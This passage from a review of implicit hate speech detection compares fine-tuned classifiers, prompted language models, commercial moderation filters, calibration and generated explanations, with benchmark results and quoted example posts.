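| GPT-3.5 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.4 | 73.2 |
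| Llama 3 70B | 73.9 | 77.0 |

Claude 3 Haiku's score most likely jumped because the model had often refused to answer, or answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, until the two examples showed it the expected form. Two examples can't have taught it what implicit hate speech is. Kim and colleagues don't explain the jump or specify which F1 they used, but it is probably macro F1, as in the rest of the paper. If so, the original 15.8% is far worse than the 33% that a detector would get by giving every post the same label. If refusals and unreadable answers explain the low score, it is very weak evidence about Haiku's ability to recognise hate speech. All four models are now out of date, but it is still worth checking for refusals before concluding that a newer model can't do the task.

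Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a smaller effect of the same kind. Gajewska and colleagues tested it on 600 ToxiGen statements, 100 for each of six groups. Its average F1 on hateful statements was 56.2% with no examples, 64.8% with examples and 71.5% with step-by-step reasoning. Almost all the improvement came from recall, which rose from 42% to 59% as the model labelled more statements hateful. With every prompt, it correctly classified at least 95% of the harmless statements.

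*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more specialised prompt to try to make a model treat groups alike. It replaces the group named in a post with other groups and compares the scores. If the scores differ too much, a second prompt tells the model to judge the sentence without regard to the group. In the paper's example, the score changes from 0.88 to 0.72 for Black people, from 0.69 to 0.71 for white people and from 0.82 to 0.73 for immigrants.

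This is less impressive than it looks, because the second prompt tells the model to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other. The rule for when to use that prompt is also odd, because the correction starts only when a risk score reaches 0.35, and the variance of the original three scores (about 0.006) adds only about 0.01 to that score. The same sentence can also be more hateful about one group than another. A remark about going back to the cotton fields refers to slavery if it is about Black Americans, but means little if it is about Norwegians.

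### Supplying the missing context

If a detector fails because it lacks background knowledge, a language model can supply it. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a short note on each Latent Hatred post, covering the people and events it mentions and any implicit meaning. The prompt didn't mention hate speech, so that the note would not reveal the label. A small classifier then labelled the post from vectors of its text and the note.

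Adding model-written notes raised the classifier's macro F1 from 72% to 75% when the post and the note had separate vectors. Joining the two texts first gave 73%, and having Gemini rewrite the post to include the background gave 71%. ConceptNet, an old knowledge graph that hadn't helped BERT in 2021, gave 74% here, one point less than the notes. Asking Gemini directly for the label gave 70%.

The notes also introduced errors. The classifier missed 158 hateful posts that it had caught without them, and flagged 187 harmless posts that it had passed. One of the harmless posts warned people against becoming a "groyper", a follower of an American far-right movement. The note explained what groypers believe, and the classifier apparently attributed those beliefs to the post's writer.

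Ordinary fine-tuned BERT scores about 78% on Latent Hatred, higher than this system does with its notes, though the comparison is rough because the selections of tweets differ. The notes improved a classifier that used ready-made vectors, but they may add less to a fully fine-tuned model.

Liartis and colleagues give a model information about offensive terms. They collected terms that Wiktionary marks as derogatory or offensive and filtered them down to 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a description for each entry, covering the term's offensive and harmless meanings and the characteristic it targets. Two legal experts checked all the Greek entries and a tenth of the English and French ones, and found over 90% of those they checked satisfactory.

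The system searches a post for these terms and gives any matching entry to a language model, which decides whether the writer used the term offensively. The Greek word for "sister", for example, can also mean a nun or serve as an insult to gay men. Separately, a language model checks the whole post, without the vocabulary, for attacks on a group. The system flags the post if either check finds hate speech. In a human evaluation, the combination outperformed the language model without the vocabulary.

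Because either check is enough to flag a post, the vocabulary can add flags but can't remove them. It should help most with rare insults and words with a second meaning. It can't help with the post about the best places to live, which contains no derogatory term.

Gajewska and colleagues give the model information about the target group. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as moderator. It labels the post as hateful, not hateful or unsure, and decides whether to consult a second copy, which acts as a representative of the group and uses Wikipedia articles about it. For a post expressing a wish that America would return to how things were in the South, the second copy would have material on slavery and segregation. The moderator then makes the final decision.

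This raised the average F1 on hateful statements to 84.0%, compared with 71.5% for step-by-step reasoning, and recall rose to 75%. Without the adviser, the moderator scored only 48.6% and caught none of the hateful statements about LGBTQ people, although the same model caught 43% of them with a plain prompt. The moderator's instructions evidently made it flag less when it had no adviser, so comparing it with and without the adviser exaggerates the adviser's benefit. The 12.5-point gain over step-by-step reasoning is the fairer estimate.

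Even that gain calls for some caution. The system receives the target group along with the post, whereas a platform would first have to work out which group the post targets. Gajewska and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 81–85% on ToxiGen with structured prompts, though that work probably used different statements. And a model given Wikipedia articles can supply the history behind an insult, but it isn't a member of the community and can't show how far the group's members disagree.

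### Routing posts by type

These methods take a lot of computation to run on every post. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents FAID, a system that first uses BERT to sort posts into three types: those whose meaning is clear from the words themselves, those that refer to a hidden target or event, and those that need missing context. It learns to do this from just 15 labelled examples.

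BERT then labels the surface posts by itself. For posts with a hidden reference, GPT-4 writes an explanation and BERT labels the post and explanation together. GPT-4 labels the posts that need context, using a written guide. Four GPT-4 agents prepare this guide in advance from ten labelled posts: one makes a prediction, one looks for mistakes in its reasoning, one revises the guide, and one rejects changes that fit only a single post.

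On Latent Hatred, FAID had an F1 of 71.5% on hateful posts, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4 with a simple prompt. DuPL, a system in which agents debate the possible hateful elements of each post, had a higher F1 than FAID (74.0%) but a lower accuracy (66.9% compared with 69.6%). FAID also made fewer language model calls, about 0.7 per post compared with 2.47 for DuPL.

The sorting works well. When Wang and colleagues replaced the system's categories with human ones, accuracy on Latent Hatred rose by only 0.6 points. But using BERT to save money on the posts sorted as easy lowers accuracy on them by about seven points. BERT labelled 63.7% of these posts correctly, while the GPT-4 agents would have reached 71.0%.

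FAID's scores on posts with a hidden reference are probably higher than they would be in live use, because it trains on the test posts before giving its final answers. It labels these posts itself, without using the human labels, and trains on the labels that several versions of the model agree on. A moderator who has to decide on a post as it arrives can't train the model this way first.

### A recent model on ordinary tweets

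All these datasets contain a far higher share of hate speech than a platform does. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew representative samples from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of these tweets, and an average of 0.29% were hateful across eight languages.

When hate speech is this rare, most of the tweets that even a good detector flags are harmless. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 tweets, it finds 261 of the 290 hateful ones and flags almost 5,000 harmless ones, so about 5% of the flagged tweets are hateful.

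Tonneau and colleagues found this problem with every detector they tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a zero-shot prompt, which had high recall but very low precision. The result covers all hate speech, with no separate score for implicit hate, and a zero-shot prompt may not get the model's best performance. Other papers from 2026 rely on older models, such as GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models handle implicit hate speech.

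### Cost, data, new language and written policies

Fine-tuned classifiers need by far the least computing power to run. In tests by Wang and colleagues on SBIC, a small fine-tuned model took 0.05 seconds per post, compared with 1.84 seconds for FAID and 6.40 seconds for DuPL. At 0.7 calls per tweet, FAID would need about 260 million language model calls a day to handle 375 million daily tweets. Fine-tuned classifiers can also be trained on modest hardware. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* used a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory.

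A cheap classifier can still be useful for choosing which posts a language model or a person should check. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best conventional classifiers scored highest. Someone who checked only those would read roughly 22 tweets for each hateful one, compared with about 345 if they checked every tweet. But the classifier may give implicit hate speech, such as an insinuation, a low score, and then nobody would check it.

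The trained classifiers need thousands of labelled posts, and judging by the scores on SBIC and DynaHate, a platform would probably have to label more for each new community. Prompting needs a handful of examples or none. The community adviser can be used for any group that has good Wikipedia articles, though Gajewska and colleagues tested it on only six large groups.

Large language models also have an advantage with new slang, as long as it has had time to enter their training text. Roy and colleagues found that the models of 2023 missed hateful posts containing an insult that blends "Muslim" with "rat". *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) found that newer models generally understood that insult and similar ones in posts. One model still failed to recognise "Abdul" as an insult, apparently because it took the word for the target's name. For a term too recent for any model to know,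 a vocabulary like that of Liartis and colleagues works better, because someone can add an entry the same day.

Prompting is most clearly better than fine-tuning when a platform changes its rules. A fine-tuned classifier learns the platform's policy only from its training labels, so adding a rule about reclaimed slurs means relabelling posts. With a prompted model, the platform can edit the instructions instead. Liartis and colleagues did this while developing their system, adding instructions on reclaimed language and a rule that quoted hate speech doesn't count as hateful.

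A model may not apply such rules consistently. Adding definitions to the prompts raised macro F1 by only three to six points in Roy and colleagues' study, but Röttger and colleagues' human annotators also needed more than a definition. The equivalent test for a current model would give it a platform's full guidelines and compare its labels with those of trained moderators.

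## Which posts detectors get wrong

A detector can miss a hateful post or flag a harmless one. To see why posts slip through, ElSherief and colleagues read 100 hateful tweets that their best detector had labelled harmless. This was the version of BERT trained on extra paraphrases. They noted what made the tweets hard:

| Difficulty | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How the tweet presents a group or person | 25% | The headline "three Muslims convicted" |
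| An implied link between clauses | 19% | "I like him and he's white" |
| Idiom or colloquial phrasing | 17% | "infrastructure is the white man's game" |
| A coded symbol | 15% | Triple brackets around "they", an antisemitic sign |
| Irony | 15% | "hey kids, wanna replace white people" |
| An unstated social assumption | 11% | A claim that people of colour need white people and not the reverse |
| Metaphor | 7% | "a mongrel future", for a world without white people |

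The shares add up to 109%, presumably because some tweets were hard in more than one way.

Coded symbols are the easiest to handle because someone can add them to a list. Most of the other tweets require an inference. For example, a reader of "I like him and he's white" has to work out that the writer means "I like him because he's white."

The headline about convicted Muslims is even harder to classify because a newspaper could print the same three words. If they are hateful, it is because a hate group chose to post them, probably alongside many similar headlines. A detector given only the tweet lacks that context, so adding the account's other posts to the input might help more than using a better model.

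The detector missed 36.3% of the tweets classed as incitement, 29.6% of white grievance and 23.3% of stereotypes, but only 12.3% of inferiority language, 9.3% of irony and 5.5% of threats. BERT had helped find extra examples of the last three types, which probably made them easier to detect. Incitement may be hard to detect because it includes boasts about the in-group, which don't mention anyone the writer wants to demean.

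### Filters that wait for a slur

Twitch, a live-streaming site, offers streamers a filter for chat comments called AutoMod. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up streams that only they could see and posted more than 107,000 comments from the datasets SBIC, DynaHate, ToxiGen and Latent Hatred. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful comments overall, but only 6–7% of those from ToxiGen and Latent Hatred, the two datasets of implicit hate speech. About 90% of the comments it missed contained no profanity.

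The researchers then took 110 offensive SBIC comments that AutoMod had let through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group with a slur for it. AutoMod blocked all 110. This was correct, since the slurs made the comments worse, but the comments were already offensive without them.

AutoMod also blocked harmless comments that contained sensitive phrases. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 such phrases from SBIC and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements that used them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering context. Making AutoMod stricter doesn't solve the problem, because it then blocks nearly all of these harmless statements and still misses most implicit hate speech.

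Hartmann and colleagues found more variation among the five commercial services they audited in 2024. On ToxiGen, Google's Perspective API missed 75.4% of hateful statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. Google's Natural Language API missed 35.5% and wrongly flagged 39.1%. Microsoft's service missed 63.9% and Amazon's 51.9%. The paper reports that OpenAI's missed 33.2%, but the accuracy it reports for the same test implies about 54%.

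Some of these misses come from the score threshold the researchers chose for counting a post as hateful. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, much higher than its 61.6% accuracy. It often gave hateful statements higher scores than harmless ones, but not high enough to count as hateful. A lower threshold would catch more hateful statements but also wrongly flag more harmless ones.

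Hartmann and colleagues also masked individual words in misclassified posts to see how the scores changed. Words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" shifted the scores of hateful statements towards harmless. This is a particular problem for implicit hate speech, which can phrase an insult as a compliment.

### Harmless posts that name a group

In Latent Hatred, ElSherief and colleagues found that their detectors wrongly flagged tweets because they gave too much weight to words such as "Jew" and "Black" and misclassified any discussion of diversity as white grievance.

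As with SBIC's posts about Jewish people, the training data explains much of this. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences in HateXplain with neutral words for minorities were labeled hateful.

The commercial services had the same weakness. Google's Natural Language API flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. To test whether the words themselves were responsible, Hartmann and colleagues replaced neutral words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. On average, "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while words for Latino people mostly lowered it. Swapping words for Muslims had little effect on Google's scores, although the service performed badly on posts about them. They suspect that it reacts to related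 words such as "Islam".

Early language models often made this mistake too. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral on 1,200 Latent Hatred tweets, half of them hateful. One prompt asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whom it targeted. The precision and recall scores imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless tweets, Mixtral 53% and Llama 2 56%. With a multiple-choice prompt, Mixtral flagged nearly every tweet, including about 93% of the harmless ones.

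Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmless posts that combine a sensitive group with a sensitive topic. Their example is "vandals target black women Maryland home", which only reports an attack on Black women. The models did much better on ToxiGen, where harmless statements rarely combine the two. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading examples. The researchers didn't vary the group and the topic separately to see which mattered.

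### Topics the model brings to the post

Some wrongly flagged comments name no group. GPT-3.5 labeled the comment "Yes you are." toxic. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive terms. Their data had over five times as many harmless comments without such terms as with them, so GPT-4o was still much less likely to flag a harmless comment that had none.

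The researchers suspected that models infer a hostile setting for short comments. They collected comments of under ten words from news sites that a model had wrongly flagged as hateful, and asked the same model who had probably written each one and in what situation. They then measured how much closer each topic was to the inferred situation than to the comment, and repeated this for comments that the model had correctly judged not hateful. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories stood out in the false positives, while racial topics differed little between the two groups.

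This doesn't contradict the evidence on group names, because the method measures what the model adds to a comment. If the comment already mentions Black people, an imagined scene about Black people adds nothing new, so it scores close to zero.

The imagined scenes don't prove that the topic caused the mistake, so Wang and colleagues tested this directly. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, such as one saying that the comment came from a discussion about politics. Compared with a neutral introduction, mentioning politics raised the false-positive rate by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for GPT-3.5. The largest increase, 1.2 points, came from mentioning Republicans to GPT-3.5. Topics therefore affect the label, but these shifts are too small to explain most false positives.

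Rudeness is a more common cause of error. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 0.5% of ordinary tweets that the best conventional classifiers scored as most hateful, and found that 38% were offensive but didn't attack a protected group.

### Whether newer models still do this

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on group names. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that includes 421 templates appearing in identical form for seven groups. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless ones passed, was above 95% for all four models.

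False positives caused by group names had largely disappeared. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group, partly because the test includes reclaimed slurs only for some groups. Those slurs accounted for 8 of the 13 mistakes on sentences about Black people. When the sentences differed only in the group named, the gap shrank to 3.6 points.

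Some models now made a different mistake, missing hateful sentences about women. Hy4 missed them 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't significantly reduce the gap.

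Hy4's answer on that sentence is defensible, because the two versions don't mean quite the same thing. People say "women like you" to someone they find annoying, whereas "trans people like you" draws attention to the person's identity. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

All four models still confused rudeness with hate speech. They made the same mistake on 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse that didn't target a protected group, such as "You are human garbage."

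*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on text that older language models had written about 34 groups. Judged against human labels, GPT-5-mini called harmless texts hateful (748 times) more often than it called hateful texts harmless (270 times). Its F1 score was roughly 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people, but 0.96 for texts about Christians. The texts differed between groups, which may explain part of the gap.

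Newer models are clearly less likely to flag a post just because it names a group. However, HateCheck consists mostly of open attacks in simple sentences, and neither study tested the strongest current models on tweets like those in Latent Hatred. The studies therefore don't show how often those models still misclassify a news headline about a minority.

### Confidence that doesn't identify the mistakes

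A platform could tolerate these mistakes if the detector were well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy. About 80% of the labels it gave with 80% confidence would then be correct. The platform could act on the high-confidence labels and send the doubtful posts to human reviewers.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the labels into bins by confidence, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

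ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of labels in a bin and N is the total. A detector can have a low ECE even if a platform can't use its confidence to choose which posts a person should check. For example, if a detector is 75% confident in every label and gets 75% of them right, its ECE is zero. But if people check the posts below a confidence cut-off, a cut-off of 80% would send them every post, and one of 70% would send them none.

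Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. They measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage, by counting how often it repeated its answer across several prompts, and by reading the probability it gave to the answer. With each method, the scores clustered in a narrow range that hardly changed between easy and hard datasets. GPT-3.5's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.054 on Latent Hatred and 0.144 on ToxiGen, where the model was right far more often but its confidence didn't rise to match.

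AUC can also measure whether a model is more confident in its correct labels than in its wrong ones. For Mixtral's stated percentages, AUC was about 0.50 on all three datasets, no better than guessing. GPT-3.5's probabilities scored 0.96 on ToxiGen. They were least useful on Latent Hatred, the dataset with the most mistakes to find, where they scored only 0.67.

The stated percentages may cluster partly because the models copied the example confidences in the prompt. Its six examples ranged from 60% to 90%, averaging 73%, and the models' answers often fell between 70% and 80%. Copying can't explain the clustering in the other two measures.

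Stated confidence is more useful for some newer models than for others. Wang and Song report an AUC of 0.93 for GLM's stated confidence and 0.90 for DeepSeek's, but 0.78 for MiniMax's. MiniMax was at least 90% confident in 84% of its mistakes, so people who checked only the labels with confidence below 90% would see about one in six of its mistakes. HateCheck is an easy test, and the results from 2024 suggest that confidence may be less useful on harder posts.

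### What a million posts would look like

Because hate speech is rare, most flags are wrong even with a good detector. The hypothetical example below shows what would change that. A platform receives one million posts, 1% of them hateful. Its detector has a recall of 73%, like the best one in the Latent Hatred study, and wrongly flags 15% of harmless posts. The 15% is slightly optimistic, because the scores of the study's detector imply a rate of about 20%.

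- Of the 10,000 hateful posts, the detector flags 7,300.
- Of the 990,000 harmless posts, it flags 148,500.
- Precision is 7,300 / 155,800, or 4.7%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,300 | 148,500 | 4.7% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 10,000 | 148,500 | 6.3% |
| 10% of posts are hateful | 73,000 | 135,000 | 35.1% |
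| 0.29% of posts are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues measured | 2,117 | 149,565 | 1.4% |
| False-positive rate falls to 1% | 7,300 | 9,900 | 42.4% |

Catching every hateful post would barely improve precision. Reducing the false positive rate would help far more, but it would have to fall to about 0.7% for half the flags to be correct.

If a model explained every flag in the original example, it would write 155,800 explanations, and 148,500 of them would justify flagging posts that aren't hateful. That is about 20 for every explanation of a hateful post. A platform that tested explanations only on hateful posts would never check the ones written for false flags, which are the most common kind.

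A second model could check the flags first. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and removed 90% of the wrong ones, 6,570 correct flags and 14,850 wrong ones would remain, a precision of about 31%. But this assumes that the second model is no more likely than usual to fail on the posts the first got wrong. All four of Wang and Song's models got 26 of the same sentences wrong, over nine times as many as expected if their mistakes were independent. A second model might therefore repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

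A model asked to explain why a harmless post was flagged has to find something hateful in it. Wang and colleagues asked GPT to explain why comments it had wrongly flagged were toxic. For "Can you read?", it wrote that the commenter probably meant to belittle someone's intelligence. The prompt had already labelled the comment toxic, and a system that explains only flagged posts would do the same.

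*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of memes, gives a worse example. Two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, flagged a neutral meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". Haiku's explanation was that the meme used "stereotypical and offensive language" about a religious or ethnic group. The meme contained no such language, but an overworked moderator might read only the explanation and have no way of knowing that.

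## Generating an explanation of a flagged post

Early systems explained a hateful post by generating text that continued it. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next word of a text. Trained on posts followed by their implied statements, it learns to write an implied statement after a new post. ElSherief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 this way using the 6,346 implicit posts in Latent Hatred. They used 75% of the posts for training, 12.5% for choosing the settings and 12.5% for testing.

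### Continuing the post

Each training example is one long sequence:

x = (start, t₁, …, tₙ, separator, g₁, g₂, …, separator, s₁, s₂, …, end)

The t's are the tokens of the post (words or pieces of words), the g's spell out the target group and the s's spell out the implied statement. "Start", "separator" and "end" stand for special markers. Training minimises the cross-entropy over the sequence:

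loss = − Σ over l of log P(x_l | x₁, …, x_{l−1})

A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The loss rewards text that resembles what annotators wrote, whether or not the statement follows from the post.

After training, GPT-2 receives only the post. It writes the target group first and the implied statement second, so a mistake about the group can carry over into the statement.

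ElSherief and colleagues scored the statements with BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a human answer on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 42.3 with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. The same trained model scored 58.9 with beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences at once, in this case three. They report keeping the highest-scoring of the three candidates. If they scored the candidates against the human answer, which a live system wouldn't have, part of the gain is artificial.

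Some of GPT-2's statements were better than their scores suggest. For the tweet "white revolution is the only solution", the annotator mistakenly entered white people as the target group, so GPT-2 lost points for correctly naming non-white people. Another tweet predicted that white people would soon not be a majority anywhere. The annotator read this as accusing minorities of wanting to take over the world. GPT-2 named "whites" as the target and wrote that they "have been driven out of the country", which repeats the writer's grievance as fact.

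### Telling the model whom the post targets

Huang and colleagues gave the model the target group instead of leaving it to guess. Their Chain of Explanation prompt has four parts:

- the words "Given Text:" and the post;
- the question "Is the text hateful?" with the answer "Yes";
- the words "The target group is:" and the name of the group;
- the words "It is hateful because:", after which the model writes the implied statement.

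Although they call this prompting, they also fine-tuned the models on text in this format. They used five small models with greedy decoding. The best BLEU-1 score (BLEU for single words) was 44.2 without the prompt and 61.8 with it. The higher score came from BART, a model from Facebook's researchers. All five models improved by at least 12 points.

Huang and colleagues then removed one element at a time from BART's prompt:

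| Prompt | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 61.8 |
| Without the guiding phrases | 59.6 |
| Without the hate label | 61.9 |
| Without the target group | 45.5 |

Removing the hate label makes no difference because every post in the data is hateful, so the label is always "Yes" and adds no information.

Almost all of the gain comes from naming the target group in the prompt, and some of that is copying. Implied statements begin with the group, so the prompt contains the first words of the correct answer. If the human answer is "mexicans are incompetent", a model that writes "immigrants are lazy" matches one word in three. If the prompt names Mexicans and the model writes "mexicans are lazy", it matches two in three, although it still gets the accusation wrong.

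The prompt may still help a model interpret a post, but the score doesn't measure how much. In one example, a tweet said that illegal immigrants are not Americans, and the annotator's statement was that they should be deported. BART had the target group and scored best of the five models, but it wrote "Immigrants are taking over society", which is a different accusation.

The group also came from human annotators. They will not have read a newly flagged post, so a deployed system must predict the group, and a wrong prediction would make the explanation about the wrong people. The fixed "Yes" would also be wrong for every false positive.

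### Detecting and explaining in one model

*ToXCL* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that predicts the target group and can leave out the explanation. Earlier systems often generated the label and the explanation as one piece of text, which made them worse at detection. Trained this way, Google's Flan-T5 reached a macro F1 of 65.6% on Latent Hatred, compared with 77.2% for RoBERTa, which only assigned labels.

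ToXCL works in four steps:

1. A small model names the target group. It learned to do this from HateXplain, whose annotators had 19 categories, and reached an F1 of 69.8%.
2. The group and the post go into Flan-T5's encoder, the half of the model that turns text into vectors. A classifier attached to the encoder decides whether the post is hateful.
3. If the classifier finds the post harmless, the system outputs only a marker meaning "none".
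4. Otherwise Flan-T5's decoder, the half that writes text, produces the implied statement.

The training loss combines three aims:

loss = λ × (α × labelling loss + β × explanation loss) + γ × distance from the teacher

The teacher is a larger RoBERTa classifier, and the last term penalises ToXCL's classifier for giving different probabilities. The Greek letters are weights.

This raised macro F1 on Latent Hatred to 78.2%, slightly above RoBERTa's. Adding predicted target groups to a version without the teacher raised macro F1 from 73.7% to 75.8%, even though the predictions were often wrong.

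ToXCL's BLEU score of 68.1 for explanations isn't comparable with Chain of Explanation's lower score, because the two measure different things. Hoang and colleagues award 100 points whenever the system correctly writes nothing about a harmless post, and 0 when it explains a harmless post or fails to explain a hateful one. About 70% of the tweets in Latent Hatred are harmless, so a system that never explained anything would score about 70 on a test set with the same mix.

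In one of the paper's examples, a tweet remarks that nobody hears about white men raping women in Black neighbourhoods. The annotator recognised an accusation against Black men, but ToXCL generated the explanation "White men are rapists". Hoang and colleagues list this as a case where the system was more accurate than the annotator, but the annotator seems to have been right, since ToXCL's explanation accuses the group that the writer was defending.

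They also warn that readers may take a missing explanation to mean that a post is acceptable. But the system also writes no explanation for the hateful posts it misses.

### Training on a larger model's reasoning

An implied statement gives the conclusion of an inference without the steps. One joke in SBIC puns on "dark" humour and mentions picking cotton, and it is annotated only as implying that Black people are slaves. To connect the joke to this annotation, a reader has to know that "dark" refers to skin colour and that enslaved people picked cotton in the American South. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue in *HARE* that a model learns little from answers that leave out such steps.

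They had GPT-3.5 fill the gaps by explaining step by step why each training post was or wasn't offensive. In one version, Fr-HARE, GPT-3.5 saw only the post. In the other, Co-HARE, it also saw the human-written target group and implied statement and had to show how the post led to them. It wrote four explanations for each SBIC post and eight for each Latent Hatred post. They then asked it to label the post using each explanation, and discarded explanations that led to the wrong label. They trained smaller models on the remaining explanations, at a cost of about $40 for each version.

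The table gives F1 on hateful posts for the large version of Flan-T5. For DynaHate, the model trained on SBIC.

| Training text | Latent Hatred | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 72.9 | 67.4 |
| Label, human target group and implied statement | 73.1 | 67.4 |
| Label and Fr-HARE reasoning | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Label and Co-HARE reasoning | 76.7 | 75.0 |

GPT-3.5's reasoning improved detection considerably, especially on posts from a new source, while human-written statements of what a post implies hardly helped. The smaller models trained on GPT-3.5's reasoning scored higher on Latent Hatred than GPT-3.5 itself, which reached at most 67.2%.

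The better scores don't show that the explanations give the real reasons for the labels. HARE's models write the label before the reasoning, so the reasoning they write can't affect that label. Reasoning improves detection by changing what the models learn in training.

The filter is also weak because it checks only whether an explanation leads to the right label. One SBIC joke says that white people own pets because they can't own people any more. The annotators read it as demeaning Black people. GPT-3.5 identified the reference to slavery but also described the joke as containing a harmful stereotype about white people. Because the label was right, this explanation could go into the training data. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the finished explanations and used no human raters.

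In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) use bad explanations as well as good ones. They first fine-tune two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of T5, on HateCOT, a collection of offensive posts with model-written explanations. They then take up to 256 posts for each label in the new task and have each model explain every post once for the correct label and once for each wrong one.

If a tweet is implicit hate, for example, the model also has to argue that it is explicit hate and that it is harmless. Each argument for a wrong label is paired with the argument for the correct one, so 100 posts with three possible labels give 200 pairs. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to make the correct argument in each pair more likely and the wrong one less likely.

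Llama reached a macro F1 of 69% at sorting Latent Hatred tweets into explicit, implicit and not hateful after training on 256 posts per label, or 7% of the training data. It reached only 62% when it trained on all the data without explanations. GPT-5-chat scored 51% with no examples and 60% with 16. On the harder task of naming the type of implicit hate, SMARTER scored 60% with 57% of the data, below the 67% from full training.

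The small amounts of data don't include HateCOT, which raised macro F1 on HateXplain from 52% to 58%. The preference training then raised it to 64%.

In a second stage, each model was trained on explanations generated by the other. T5 improved on all three tasks, reaching 66% on Latent Hatred, while Llama never exceeded its earlier best score. People had preferred Llama's explanations of harmless HateXplain posts but showed no clear preference for its explanations of hateful ones.

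Nghiem and colleagues report that over 96% of the explanations agreed with their labels, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. This offers limited reassurance because the method depends on the model's ability to argue for a wrong label, so an explanation can agree with its label and still justify a false positive.

### Adding facts and toxicity scores

Other researchers have tried to give the model the background knowledge it may lack. MIXGEN, a system from 2022, attached facts from ConceptNet to each post before BART explained it. Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024), in *Tox-BART*, tested whether it mattered which facts they attached. They gave BART the 20 most relevant facts for each post, the 20 least relevant, or 20 at random:

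| Added to the post | BLEU on Latent Hatred | BLEU on SBIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4 | 72.2 |
| Most relevant facts | 47.2 | 68.4 |
| Least relevant facts | 47.4 | 69.0 |
| Random facts | 48.3 | 69.7 |

On Latent Hatred, random facts helped as much as relevant ones, so the improvement can't have come from the facts' content. On SBIC, facts of any kind lowered the score. Results with StereoKG, a small database of stereotypes collected from Twitter and Reddit, were mostly similar.

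Knowledge might still help explain hate speech despite this result. Two annotators checked the "most relevant" ConceptNet facts for 40 posts and rated them very low on usefulness for explaining the stereotype. The search looked for facts about the words in the post, but an implicit post often leaves out the words that matter.

Yadav and colleagues tried two kinds of toxicity signal instead. In one version of Tox-BART, a separate model rated each post for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity, and the system attached the six results as yes-or-no tags. This version scored 41.9 on Latent Hatred, worse than random facts. The other version attached the dataset's human annotations, including the target group and the type of hate, and scored 47.7, about the same as the facts. Like Chain of Explanation, this second version needs information that isn't available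 for a new post. On SBIC, plain BART beat both versions.

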